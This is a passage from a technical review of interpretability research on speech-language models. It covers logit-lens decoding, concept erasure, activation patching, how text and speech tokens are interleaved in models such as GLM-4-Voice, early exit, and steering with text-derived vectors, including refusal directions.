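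This largely holds for Ultravox. Billa compared it with Whisper followed by Llama 3.1 8B, the text model inside Ultravox. When classifying news by topic, the two systems had a Cohen's κ of 0.93 (κ measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its own matched system, with κ between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks that can be done from a transcript alone.

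Billa then applied the logit lens to 1,000 recordings and measured what share of the top-ranked tokens occurred in the transcript. In both models, the share was below 2% up to layer 16. In Ultravox it rose to 8% at layer 20 and 34% at layer 31, while in Qwen2-Audio it peaked at 23% at layer 28. The results for the two models aren't fully comparable, because Billa decoded only the audio positions in Ultravox but all positions in Qwen2-Audio. Text tokens appear much later in these adapter models than in SIMS-Llama, where they dominate from layer 2. This is another reason not to apply layer numbers from adapter models to models with speech tokens.

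The decoded text is enough for some tasks. Billa gave the tokens decoded from Ultravox's layer 31 to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B as if they were a transcript. The copy classified news correctly 88.1% of the time, compared with 86.7% for Ultravox. It could do this because a few words, such as "football", reveal the topic. But when judging whether film reviews were positive, the copy scored 51.3%, close to chance, while Ultravox scored 84.2%. Ultravox must therefore use information that this decoding misses.

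Billa did the erasure with LEACE, a method that removes from a hidden state everything a linear classifier could use to predict a chosen property, while changing the state as little as possible. The table shows percent accuracy after erasing different properties in nine layers at once.

| Erased property | Ultravox: news | Ultravox: reviews | Ultravox: common sense | Qwen2-Audio: news | Qwen2-Audio: reviews | Qwen2-Audio: common sense |
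|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9 | 86.1 | 70.4 | 80.6 | 83.0 | 63.6 |
| First word of the recording | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Characters, frame by frame | 9.0 | 63.8 | 44.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Character counts | 5.9 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 6.5 |
| Pitch and energy | 70.0 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 75.1 | 79.1 | 57.1 |
| Random directions | 78.9 | 84.6 | 58.6 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 51.0 |

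Billa concludes that both models need their text representations, but the accuracies are too low for that to be the only explanation. A model that had lost the content of a review could still guess between two options and be right about half the time, so a score of 0% means that it no longer produced usable answers. Billa applied the erasure at every step, including while the model was writing its answer, so it probably damaged the model's ability to write as well as the information from the recording. Erasing the first word did the most harm, which also suggests this, since the first word of a news item rarely determines its topic.

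The random control removes the same number of directions, 159 out of about 4,096, but random directions probably carry much less of the information the model uses than directions chosen to predict words. Applying the same erasure to written prompts would be a better control. If accuracy falls to zero there too, the result isn't specific to speech. Limiting the erasure to the audio positions would also help, because the model could then still write normally. Billa's erasure tests didn't include factual questions, so they don't directly test the retrieval that Modica and colleagues traced.

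### Moving hidden states between text and speech

The most direct test of transfer would be to insert hidden states from a written prompt at the speech positions of a spoken prompt and see whether the model gives the written prompt's answer. No published study appears to have done this in a model with discrete speech tokens. Xiang and colleagues came close in adapter models by rotating speech vectors toward text vectors, but they kept each speech vector's original length.

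In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) exchanged components instead of hidden states. They looked for the attention heads and feed-forward neurons that Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox need to answer questions about a statement such as "Stoppard has been married three times", once with the statement in text and once in speech. About 20% of the components were sufficient in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox. Exchanging the components found for speech with those found for text lowered performance only slightly at the positions of the question and the answer, but to nearly random at the positions of the statement. Both adapter models thus seem to process incoming speech and text differently but use the same later steps for both. The answer was always in the statement, though, so the experiment doesn't cover facts stored in the models' weights.

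In SpiritLM, the test could use two countries. The researcher would

1. run the written prompt "The capital of Italy is" and save the hidden states of "Italy" after each layer,
2. run the spoken prompt "The capital of Spain is", followed by the marker for a text answer,
3. overwrite the hidden states at the speech positions of "Spain" in one layer with the saved ones for "Italy", and
4. compare the probabilities of "Rome" and "Madrid".

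With D = log P(Rome) − log P(Madrid), the result is

transfer(ℓ) = (D_patched − D_Spain) / (D_Italy − D_Spain),

where D_Spain and D_Italy come from the two unedited spoken prompts. A value of 1 means that the written "Italy" changes the answer as much as saying "Italy" would. Using two different countries matters because with the same country in both prompts, an edit that did nothing would look like a success.

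"Italy" may be one text token while "Spain" covers eight speech positions, so the researcher has to choose how to fill all eight. The simplest option is to copy the hidden state of the last text token into each position. If the name has several text tokens, their hidden states can be spread over the speech positions in order. With n text tokens and m speech positions, speech position i receives the hidden state of text token ⌈i · n / m⌉, so two text tokens would each fill four of the eight positions. Dynamic time warping, which Hsu and colleagues used to measure similarity, can align written and spoken versions of the same name, but "Italy" and "Spain" have no natural alignment.

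Copying one state into eight positions creates another problem, because eight identical states receive more attention than one. To measure this effect, the researcher could instead fill the positions with hidden states from a spoken "Italy", stretched or compressed to fit. If this also changes the answer only a little, the procedure is at fault. Inserting the written form of an unrelated word such as "table" would show how much any text vector disturbs the model.

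Some newer designs would largely avoid the mismatch between the number of positions that written and spoken names occupy. The model in *Latent Speech-Text Transformer* (2025) groups HuBERT codes into longer units, and one version aligns each unit with a span of text.

The exchange should also run in reverse, inserting the average hidden state of a spoken "Italy" at the position of a written "Spain". *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) uses two-way exchanges between imagined and vocalized speech to test which activations are sufficient for good decoding and which are necessary. In SpiritLM, inserting text states at speech positions would test whether the later layers can use them in a spoken sentence. Success in the first layers would show little, because SpiritLM was trained on sentences that mix written and spoken words. Inserting speech states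 at text positions would test whether they contain what factual recall from text requires, which is closer to the question that Modica and colleagues asked.

A further variation, back-patching, would insert a later layer's hidden states into an earlier layer of the same prompt. In SpiritLM, the similarity between spoken and written words rises up to layer 20 of 32, while the subject of a written prompt affects the answer most in earlier layers. A spoken name might therefore become text-like only after the layers that look up the fact. If back-patching improved recall, this delay would be a likely cause of the weaker performance on speech.

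Results from other models are mixed. When Cho and colleagues used back-patching on prompts whose text and audio contradicted each other, the share of answers that followed the audio rose from 35% to 46%. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) rebuilt the task with a different speech synthesizer and found no measurable gain, as 14 of 300 answers improved and 12 got worse. In vision-language models, *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) reports that back-patching helped on most tasks by more than the extra computation alone would explain, but gains on factual recall were minimal in two of the models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

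## Order and ratio in the output of GLM-4-Voice, Step-Audio 2 and SpeechGPT

The tracing experiment on SpiritLM and the decoding experiments on the SIMS models used spoken prompts, in which words are not given as text before they are spoken. Assistants such as GLM-4-Voice also generate speech, usually after generating the same words as text. A researcher who decodes a word from a hidden state in such an answer therefore has to find out whether the model derived it from the speech codes or retrieved it from the earlier text.

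### What a speech position can attend to

Because attention only looks backward, a model can only copy a word that appears earlier in the sequence.

| Model and position | Current word already written? | Upcoming words already written? |
|---|---|---|
| SpiritLM, spoken span | no | no |
| GLM-4-Voice, spoken question | no | no |
| GLM-4-Voice, spoken answer | yes | yes, to the end of the latest text block |
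| Step-Audio 2, spoken answer | yes | yes, to the latest text token |
| SpeechGPT, spoken question | no | no |
| SpeechGPT, spoken answer | yes | yes, the whole answer |

StepFun's Step-Audio 2 takes in continuous audio features, like an adapter model, but its output alternates between text tokens and speech tokens (*Step-Audio 2 Technical Report*, 2025). Speech tokens appear only in its answers, and copying is possible only at those positions.

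Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4-Voice to produce speech from both the spoken question and the written answer. This rewards copying, because finding the current word in the text helps the model predict the next speech code. A word decoded during a spoken answer may therefore come from a mechanism for reading aloud rather than from the implicit transcription seen in SIMS-Llama. Decoding the next word is also not necessarily evidence of prediction, as it is in SIMS-Llama, because that word is usually already in the text.

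Spoken questions avoid this problem, but the first question in a conversation is the safest to test because later ones may repeat words from the model's previous answer, which stays in the sequence as text. GLM-4-Voice and SpeechGPT were also trained on speech recognition, so a word decoded from their question positions could result from that training. The models in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* were not trained on that task.

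### How far the text runs ahead

Zeng and colleagues chose GLM-4-Voice's ratio of 13 text tokens to 26 speech tokens so that the model would generate text before the speech that voices it. Liquid AI's LFM2-Audio uses the same ratio in smaller blocks of 6 text tokens and 12 speech tokens, and the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same reason.

Saying a text token takes more than two speech tokens, however. Huang, Chiang and Lee (2026), in *SPAR-K*, counted the tokens in about 2,500 responses from GLM-4-Voice and found that 81.2% were speech tokens. That gives

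81.2 / 18.8 ≈ 4.3 speech tokens per text token.

Thirteen text tokens therefore take about 56 speech tokens to voice, but only 26 follow in the same cycle, enough for about six text tokens. In each full cycle, the text moves further ahead of the speech by about 30 speech tokens, or 2.4 seconds at 12.5 tokens a second.

The lead adds up over an answer. Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STITCH*, report that GLM-4-Voice's answers to questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, contain 51.7 text tokens on average, or almost exactly four blocks. At the average rate, an answer of 52 text tokens would unfold like this:

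| Speech block | Text tokens written so far | Speech tokens in the block | Text tokens it voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 26 | 1 to 6 |
| 2 | 26 | 26 | 7 to 12 |
| 3 | 39 | 26 | 13 to 18 |
| 4 | 52 | about 147 | 19 to 52 |

About 65% of the speech comes after the text has ended. The distance between a text token and its speech grows from 13 positions at the start of the answer to about 145 at the end.

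These figures are calculated from averages, so individual words will vary. Long words take more speech tokens than short ones, and pauses take speech tokens without voicing any text. The pattern should still hold, because the text would stop getting further ahead of the speech only if the model spoke a text token every 0.16 seconds, about twice its average speed.

A researcher who pairs each speech block with the text block before it will therefore compare the wrong words. In the example, the second speech block contains audio for words from the first text block. *Subspace Control* (2026) prints a training sequence in GLM-4-Voice's format whose first text block is "Answer: D. outside. Explanation: billy is an animal,". At the average rate, the 26 speech tokens after it would cover the words only up to about "outside". The last text block contains only "stand outside." and all the remaining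 speech follows it. To pair words correctly, the researcher can transcribe the audio with word timings. GLM-4-Voice's speech tokens come at a constant rate, so a word's timing gives its position among the speech tokens.

Step-Audio-2-mini, the smaller released version of Step-Audio 2, produces four speech tokens after each text token. Speech tokens should then make up 80% of its output, and Huang and colleagues measured 79.5%. Taken at face value, the measured share means that speaking one text token takes 3.9 speech tokens and that the text stays close to the corresponding speech, so neighbouring text and speech tokens would roughly match.

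But according to the technical report, the model pads the end of the sequence to maintain the ratio. If Huang and colleagues counted the padding, the share would be close to 80% no matter how far the text ran ahead of the speech. Step-Audio 2 uses the speech tokenizer of CosyVoice 2, which *MOSS-Speech* (2025) lists at 25 tokens a second, so four speech tokens last only 0.16 seconds. GLM-4-Voice takes about 0.35 seconds to say a text token. At that speed, Step-Audio-2-mini would need 8.6 speech tokens per text token, so with only four it would finish writing before it had spoken half of the answer. Without padding, speech would then make up about 90% of its output. This calculation assumes that the two models speak at similar speeds and split text into tokens of similar length, but it makes the match with 80% weak evidence that text and speech stay together. Here, too, a researcher should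 check the word timings before pairing neighbouring tokens.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models for Simple Streaming Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, trained small text-to-speech models that differed only in how they alternated text and speech. They found that changing the ratio simultaneously affects how far speech tokens are from their text, how much upcoming text they can attend to, and how often speech comes before its text. A shorter distance ties the speech more closely to its text but leaves less upcoming text to draw on.

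Block size also affects the error rate. When the model alternated one text token with two speech tokens, it got 4.61% of the words wrong when speaking new text in a given voice. The error rate was 5.96% with blocks of 12 text tokens and 24 speech tokens, and 4.16% with all the text first. These models use 50 speech tokens a second, so the best ratio for them may not be the best for GLM-4-Voice. But if decoding gave different results in GLM-4-Voice and Step-Audio 2, any of these factors could be the reason.

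### Separating copied words from recognised ones

One control is to hide the written answer from the speech positions. If a_ij is the share of attention that speech position i gives to position j, and T is the set of text positions in the answer, the researcher replaces the attention with

a′_ij = 0 for j in T, and a′_ij = a_ij / Σ_{k not in T} a_ik otherwise.

This has to happen in every layer and at every speech position, because earlier speech positions could otherwise pass on what they took from the text. The speech codes should stay the same as in the normal answer, since the model might generate different speech without the text. If "mat" remains decodable, the model can derive it from the speech codes or guess it from context. If "mat" is no longer decodable, the result is harder to interpret, because the edit may have disrupted the model in general. GLM-4-Voice's pre-training included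 speech without text, but in dialogue training it learned to generate speech with the written answer available.

Replacing the written word avoids some of this ambiguity. The researcher changes "mat" to "rug" in the text, keeps the speech codes for "mat", and decodes the hidden states at the positions of those codes. Decoding "rug" would indicate that the model copied the word from the text, while "mat" would indicate that it recognised the word from its sounds. At the word's first speech code, the model has little besides the text to go on, so "rug" is likely. If the decoded word changes to "mat" as more codes arrive, the model is using the sounds as well. The replacement should have the same number of tokens as the original so that all positions stay the same.

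Chiang and colleagues have already replaced earlier text in a model built on GLM-4-Voice, though for a different purpose. Their model writes blocks of reasoning that it doesn't speak, and they substituted reasoning from other models. Reasoning from stronger models generally improved the answers, while reasoning from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 made them worse. The model therefore uses this earlier text. But the researchers scored the written part of each answer, so the experiment doesn't show what the hidden states at speech positions contain.

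A third control needs no intervention and compares upcoming words the model has already written with words it hasn't. In the example with 52 text tokens, near the end of the first speech block, tokens 7 to 13 have been written but not yet spoken, and tokens from 14 on have been neither written nor spoken. Recall should drop sharply between tokens 13 and 14 if the model retrieves upcoming words from the text, and decline gradually with distance if it predicts them. The comparison has to leave out the block's last speech position, because the model's next output there is text token 14, and the logit lens would show it for that reason alone.

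This comparison doesn't work for the current word, because GLM-4-Voice has nearly always written it already. Answers spoken without any text would help here. GLM-4-Voice can produce them, which would allow a comparison within one model, but *MOSS-Speech* describes them as noticeably weaker than its text-guided answers. The paper's own model, MOSS-Speech, also speaks without writing first, and its tokenizer is a further-trained version of GLM-4-Voice's. The model processes text and speech in the same 32 layers, then uses a separate four-layer branch for each kind of output. A word decoded from the shared layers during a direct spoken answer would have no written copy in that answer.

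Comparing MOSS-Speech with GLM-4-Voice would not isolate the effect of the text, because the two models also differ in other ways. The training variants in *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) would isolate it better, since they use data from the same sources but arrange the output differently. They include one that outputs text and speech tokens in a 10:15 ratio, one that outputs all of the text before the speech, and one that outputs only speech.

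### SpeechGPT's chain and the effect of writing first

When SpeechGPT answers a spoken question, it writes any word that occurs in both the question and the answer twice before saying it, once in the transcript and once in the written answer. A replacement experiment would have to change both copies. If the question is written, the model skips the transcript, so the word's only written copies are in the question itself and the written answer.

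Zhang and colleagues don't report how well SpeechGPT answers without the intermediate text. They evaluated it on example conversations and list the need to write a text answer first as a limitation. Zeng and colleagues include SpeechGPT in their comparison of spoken question answering, but only with written answers. They report the percentage of correct answers, both written and spoken, for two other models, GLM-4-Voice before dialogue training and Moshi, which generates text and speech in parallel.

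| Model | Answer | Web Questions | Llama Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | text | 6.5 | 21.6 | 14.8 |
| Moshi | text | 26.6 | 62.3 | 22.8 |
| Moshi | speech | 9.2 | 21.0 | 7.3 |
| GLM-4-Voice, base | text | 32.2 | 64.7 | 39.1 |
| GLM-4-Voice, base | speech | 15.9 | 50.7 | 26.5 |

GLM-4-Voice loses 13 to 16 points when it answers in speech instead of text. Unclear pronunciation or transcription errors could explain some of this loss, but probably not all of it, because Chiang and colleagues found that scoring the audio instead of the text lowered results by about 3 to 6% in their models, which write each word before saying it.

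*Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) tests the order more directly, in models that continue a spoken prompt. It uses generative perplexity, which is lower when a text model assigns a higher probability to the transcribed continuation. A speech-only model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 151.7. A model of the same size, trained on the same amount of data, scored 58.9 when it predicted the text of its continuation before the speech. Training on interleaved data did not improve on the speech-only model in this test.

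Adding a correct transcript of the prompt lowered the score to 40.7, but with a transcript from the Whisper recogniser it was close to 58.9. If SpeechGPT behaves similarly, its written answer helps more than its transcript of the question, especially when the transcript contains errors. The benefit of writing first may be smaller in larger models. *Stream RAG* (2025) reports moderate gains in spoken-answer accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and for OpusLM.

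Decoding is also harder with SpeechGPT because its speech often doesn't match its text. When Zeng and colleagues transcribed the spoken answers and compared them with the written ones, the word error rate was 66.6%, compared with 5.7% for GLM-4-Voice. A researcher who took the correct words from SpeechGPT's written answer would therefore mislabel many speech positions, so the labels have to come from the audio. Where the audio is clear and still differs from the text, however, the mismatch works like an unplanned replacement experiment, and the researcher can check whether the hidden states correspond more closely to the written word or the spoken one.

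*STITCH* shows how much the order of earlier text matters when a question requires reasoning. Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GLM-4-Voice to write unspoken reasoning at different points and tested them on five sets of spoken maths problems. The hardest set, GSM8K, consists of word problems that take several steps to solve. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Order of output | Average of five sets | GSM8K |
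|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 63.0 | 35.7 |
| All reasoning, then text and speech | 79.1 | 64.9 |
| 100 reasoning tokens before each text block | 78.7 | 58.7 |
| 100 reasoning tokens after each speech block | 78.0 | 56.7 |

Splitting up the reasoning barely lowers the average score, but it lowers the GSM8K score by six to eight points. The versions were trained on different data, but another model, trained on examples with and without reasoning, scored 77.5% when it reasoned and 67.4% when it didn't. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having the reasoning in the sequence. In about 95% of the responses to GSM8K, every result in the spoken text had already appeared in the reasoning. A number decoded while such a model speaks would usually have been written twice already, in the reasoning and in the spoken text, so it wouldn't be evidence that the model calculates at speech positions.

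### Heads trained for each layer

The most detailed layer-by-layer results on GLM-4-Voice come from *SPAR-K*, but they use trained output heads instead of the plain logit lens, which can be unreliable in earlier layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, a text model, the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on an example in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). The tuned lens addresses this by learning a translation for each layer ℓ,

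p_ℓ = softmax( W · Norm( A_ℓ h + b_ℓ ) ),

where A_ℓ and b_ℓ are trained and the output matrix W stays fixed. Huang and colleagues instead trained a separate output head for each layer of GLM-4-Voice and Step-Audio-2-mini, using 18,000 dialogues and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Each head learned to reproduce the prediction of the last layer L by minimizing

loss_ℓ = − Σ_v p_L(v) log p_ℓ(v),

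where v runs over the vocabulary.

At a speech position, the last layer predicts the next speech code, so these heads learn to predict that code too. If a middle layer also represented the spoken word as text, the head wouldn't be trained to output that word. The results therefore can't confirm or rule out implicit transcription in GLM-4-Voice. A tuned lens trained only at text positions and then applied at speech positions would be more useful, because it could correct for differences between layers without learning to predict speech codes.

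Huang and colleagues let GLM-4-Voice answer normally, then checked which speech code each head would have chosen at every speech position. They also turned the codes from each layer into audio and used UTMOS-v2, an automatic rating model, to score the audio's quality from 1 to 5.

| Layer | 16 | 21 | 26 | 31 | 36 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speech code as the last layer, % | 19.1 | 22.1 | 32.8 | 39.6 | 46.2 | 100 |
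| Rated audio quality | 2.922 | 2.905 | 2.978 | 2.985 | 2.996 | 3.004 |

Even at layer 36, more than half of the codes differ from the final ones, yet the rating hardly changes. Many codes probably have close substitutes that sound almost the same. But the rating measures how natural the audio sounds, and speech with the wrong words can still sound natural. The researchers report no word error rate for this test. Each prediction also followed the correct earlier codes, so mistakes couldn't accumulate.

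Text tokens chosen by the same heads didn't make coherent sentences. This could mean that text predictions form later, but it could also result from how the heads were trained. Four fifths of GLM-4-Voice's output tokens are speech, so unless the researchers gave text extra weight, the heads learned mostly from speech positions.

### What early exit can and can't locate

Early exit saves computation by taking a token from an intermediate layer and continuing from it as if it were the model's normal output. Huang and colleagues tested this on GLM-4-Voice with three sets of factual questions and AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and scored transcripts of the audio. The mean below averages the three accuracies and an AI judge's AlpacaEval score, all on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is the word error rate between the model's text and its speech.

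| Positions with early exit | Llama Questions | TriviaQA | Web Questions | AlpacaEval | Mean | Word error rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 44.9 | 52.2 | 51.1 | 52.4 | 4.3 |
| Every second speech token, layer 36 | 60.0 | 42.0 | 50.6 | 50.7 | 50.8 | 5.4 |
| Every speech token, layer 38 | 65.3 | 45.0 | 51.4 | 44.2 | 51.5 | 43.6 |
| Every second text token, layer 36 | 42.0 | 0.0 | 21.7 | 10.0 | 18.4 | 12.8 |
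| Confident text tokens from layer 36 on, and every second speech token | 59.0 | 38.5 | 48.3 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 5.2 |

Exiting at half of the text positions lowers the mean from 52.4 to 18.4, while the same schedule at speech positions lowers it only to 50.8. The zero on TriviaQA is odd, since the model still answers 42% of Llama Questions correctly, and may be due to unusable output or a scoring problem. The drop is large even without TriviaQA.

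The order of the output may explain why exiting at layer 36 does less harm at speech positions than at text positions. When only speech tokens exit early, the model still writes its answer with all 40 layers, and the speech only has to voice that answer. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model has finished processing meaning by layer 36 at speech positions but not at text positions. Errors in text also do more harm, because a wrong text token can change the answer and everything the model writes after it, while a different speech code may sound nearly the same.

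The last row of the table suggests that most text tokens don't need the final layers either. In that row, text tokens exit early only when the head's prediction is confident enough. Their average exit layer is 38, the same as when every second text token exits at layer 36, but the mean score is 48.6 instead of 18.4, even though half of the speech tokens also exit early. The damage thus seems to come from a limited number of text tokens that are hard to predict from earlier layers.

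The content of the layers doesn't explain the speech results either. Layer 38 should predict the final codes at least as well as layer 36. Exiting at layer 38 for every speech token saves as much computation as exiting at layer 36 for every second one, but the word error rate rises to 43.6%, and human listeners rated the audio 2.08 out of 5 instead of 3.35. Huang and colleagues found that the model kept producing redundant speech after it had finished the text, possibly because its early predictions had led it away from the sequences it normally produces. Full-depth steps between the early exits seem to prevent this.

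In the alternating schedule, early exit also only postpones the skipped layers. The model computes them at the next full-depth step, so later positions can still attend to complete hidden states. Exiting early does change the token the model emits. But since exits occur only in the answer, the model has already processed the whole question at full depth. To find the layers in which GLM-4-Voice interprets a spoken question, researchers would have to intervene at the question's own positions, where the model has no written copy of the question to use.

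## Steering speech output with vectors taken from text

To steer a model, a researcher adds a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to its hidden states at chosen positions while it generates. The vector pushes the output toward some property, such as refusing a request or sounding cheerful. If a vector computed from text also works when the model listens or speaks, text and speech share a direction that the model uses.

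### A difference between two averages

Researchers usually compute a steering vector as a difference of means. They collect hidden states from a set of examples D₊ with the property and a set D₋ without it, average each set at layer ℓ, and subtract:

v(ℓ) = (1/|D₊|) Σ_{x in D₊} h(x, ℓ) − (1/|D₋|) Σ_{x in D₋} h(x, ℓ).

Whatever the two sets have in common should cancel. During generation, the researcher adds the vector with strength α at every position i in a chosen set P:

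h′(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ) + α v(ℓ).

The formula does not specify whether the examples are text or speech, where to read the hidden states, or which layer, positions and strength to use when steering. In text models, researchers compute a candidate vector for each layer and token position and then select one, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes.

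The effect of a given steering strength α depends on the length of the hidden state. A vector of length 5, added at a right angle, turns a hidden state of length 50 by about 6 degrees and one of length 10 by about 27 degrees. If speech and text hidden states differ in length, the same α could have a mild effect at text positions and a drastic one at speech positions.

### Steering models with discrete speech tokens

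A limited search found no published steering experiments on GLM-4-Voice, SpiritLM or Step-Audio 2. For other speech models, according to *SALSA* (2026), earlier methods typically change the audio encoder's output before it enters the language model, rather than changing the language model's hidden states directly.

The closest results for conversation come from Moshi, PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat, which use discrete speech tokens but process the user's speech and their own in parallel streams. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* examines what happens when a user interrupts these models. For about 0.6 seconds, PersonaPlex's middle layers continue to predict its own output more than the user's speech, so it often misses the first word. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state during speaking from the average during listening,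 and added the difference to one layer when the interruption began. They reduced this addition to zero over three time steps, or about a quarter of a second.

They tested this with interruptions such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?", where the first word is essential. PersonaPlex answered 49% correctly without an interruption, 28% when the question interrupted its own speech, and 45% when interrupted with steering. Moshi scored 43%, 22% and 34% in the same three conditions. Steering raised Raon-SpeechChat's score on interruptions from 3% to 17%. This is above its 10% without an interruption, but the standard errors are large enough that the difference between 10% and 17% could be due to chance.

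Steering can therefore improve how a model with discrete speech tokens processes speech, but this vector comes from listening and speaking, not from text. These models also combine text and speech in one hidden state at each time step, so a researcher can't steer only the text positions, which would be possible in GLM-4-Voice.

### Task vectors in two adapter models

In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) compared steering at different positions in two adapter models, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, and scored the models' written output. To compute a vector for transcription, they combined 300 recordings with instructions such as "transcribe the given speech", and combined the same recordings with instructions for other tasks, such as summarizing. They read the hidden state at the last position of each prompt. The voices and spoken words should cancel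 between the two sets of prompts, leaving the difference between the written instructions.

They then removed the instruction and added the vector instead. Without the instruction or the vector, Qwen2-Audio had a word error rate of 239.9% on LibriSpeech. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. A random vector of the same length lowered it to 196.7%, and the transcription vector lowered it to 8.35%. The vector works almost as well when it comes from a different collection of recordings (8.58%). A written instruction alone is better, at 4.18%, and combining it with the vector lowers the error rate to 3.75%.

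In Qwen2-Audio, the vectors for transcription and for emotion recognition both worked best in layers 10 to 16. The error rate of 8.35% comes from adding the transcription vector at every position, including the audio positions. Adding it only at text positions gave an error rate of 14.90%. The transcripts show that most of the recording's content survived steering at the audio positions, although Baroudi and colleagues had considered that this might destroy it.

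This comparison doesn't establish that audio positions are better places to steer. The instruction was missing, so the prompt probably contained little besides audio and left few text positions to steer before the answer began. Baroudi and colleagues also don't state whether they searched again for the best layer and strength after restricting the vector to text positions. A stronger vector at those few positions might have narrowed the gap.

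Another of their vectors comes from text alone. Both models sometimes transcribe Russian or Arabic speech in Latin letters. The researchers had them translate 30 written English sentences into the target language, computed a vector for its script, and added it while the models transcribed recordings. In Phi-4-Multimodal, the share of wrong characters for Russian fell from 91.4% to 62.2%. In Qwen2-Audio, it fell from 45.9% to 40.5% for Arabic but hardly changed for Russian. So a vector computed from written input can work on spoken input in an adapter model. But the models wrote their answers, and the choice of alphabet is a property of writing, so the result gives no reason to expect that the vector would change how a spoken answer sounds.

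### Textual refusal directions on images and video

A safety vector faces a harder test than a script vector, because it should make the model refuse harmful requests without affecting harmless ones. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested this in vision-language models, with images and video but no audio. They averaged the hidden states of harmful written requests that a model refused and subtracted the average for harmless ones that it accepted. After scaling the difference to length 1, they had a direction d, and they first steered each hidden state in proportion to how far it already pointed that way:

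h′ = h + α (h · d) d.

In most layers, steering with the direction taken from text made the models refuse harmful images more often than harmless ones, so the direction carries over to images. But the models also refused many harmless images, and Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of them when steered at layer 10.

D'Incà and colleagues found that images point toward refusal regardless of what they show. Suppose the projection h · d is 6 for a harmless image and 7 for a harmful one. Both values are strongly positive, so the formula pushes both toward refusal. If an image without content has a projection of 6.5, subtracting that value leaves −0.5 for the harmless image and 0.5 for the harmful one, so the two now differ in sign.

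Their method, MARS, estimates this offset from randomly coloured images. With μ for the average hidden state of those images, it computes

s = max(0, (h − μ) · d) d and h′ = h + α s.

The maximum leaves an input unchanged if the input points away from refusal after re-centring. MARS also sets the strength for each input and chooses the layer without using any harmful images. The table shows the percentage of images that three models refused to describe.

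| Vision-language model | Images | No steering | Steering without re-centring | Full MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | harmless | 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 | harmful | 18.2 | 26.4 | 43.3 |
| Molmo2 | harmless | 0.1 | 99.2 | 7.3 |
| Molmo2 | harmful | 0.2 | 97.1 | 68.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 | harmless | 0.5 | 63.9 | 10.3 |
| InternVL 3.5 | harmful | 11.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 |

Without re-centring, Molmo2 refuses nearly everything, so its 97.1% refusal rate on harmful images is weak evidence of safety. Re-centring makes the vector selective, though not perfectly. On VideoSafetyBench, which pairs harmful videos with harmless-looking questions, MARS raised refusals from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5. In Qwen3.5, it also lowered accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, from 50.8% to 38.2%.

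The same problem could occur with speech. If all speech hidden states share a component that happens to point toward refusal, a text vector would make a speech model refuse harmless questions too. Recordings of neutral sentences could be used to estimate this component. D'Incà and colleagues subtract μ only to calculate how far to steer, then apply the change to the original hidden state. Doing the same for speech would be gentler than rescaling speech hidden states to match text, which did harm at the input of Qwen2.5-Omni.

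### Refusal vectors for spoken requests

On audio, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, used a written refusal but computed the vector with a spoken request present. Each prompt to the model consists of a recording a and a written instruction t. The researchers appended the sentence p, "I cannot assist with that.", and measured the difference:

v = mean h(a, t + p) − mean h(a, t).

The recordings are the same in both averages, so the difference should come from the written refusal. To reduce the effect on harmless requests, they removed the part of v along the ten main directions in which harmless spoken requests vary. If the columns of U are those directions, each of length 1, the remaining vector is v − UUᵀv. They added this vector only at the positions of the generated text, which left the recording's hidden states unchanged.

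Lin and colleagues treat all their models as adapter models. The test, Figstep-audio, has 250 harmful spoken requests and 250 similarly worded harmless ones. One harmful request asks how to make a fake bank statement, and its harmless counterpart asks how to obtain an official one. The balanced score is the average of the percentage of harmful requests refused and the percentage of harmless requests not refused. Each cell shows the result without steering, then with steering.

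| Audio model | Harmful requests answered, % | Balanced score, % | Harmless requests refused, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 → 10.8 | 70.2 → 80.0 | 21.6 → not given |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 → 10.0 | 61.4 → 88.8 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 → 31.2 | 71.8 → 80.2 | 0.0 → 0.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 → 5.2 | 95.3 → 94.0 | 1.0 → 1.6 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0 → 30.0 | 71.4 → 69.2 | 0.4 → 0.8 |

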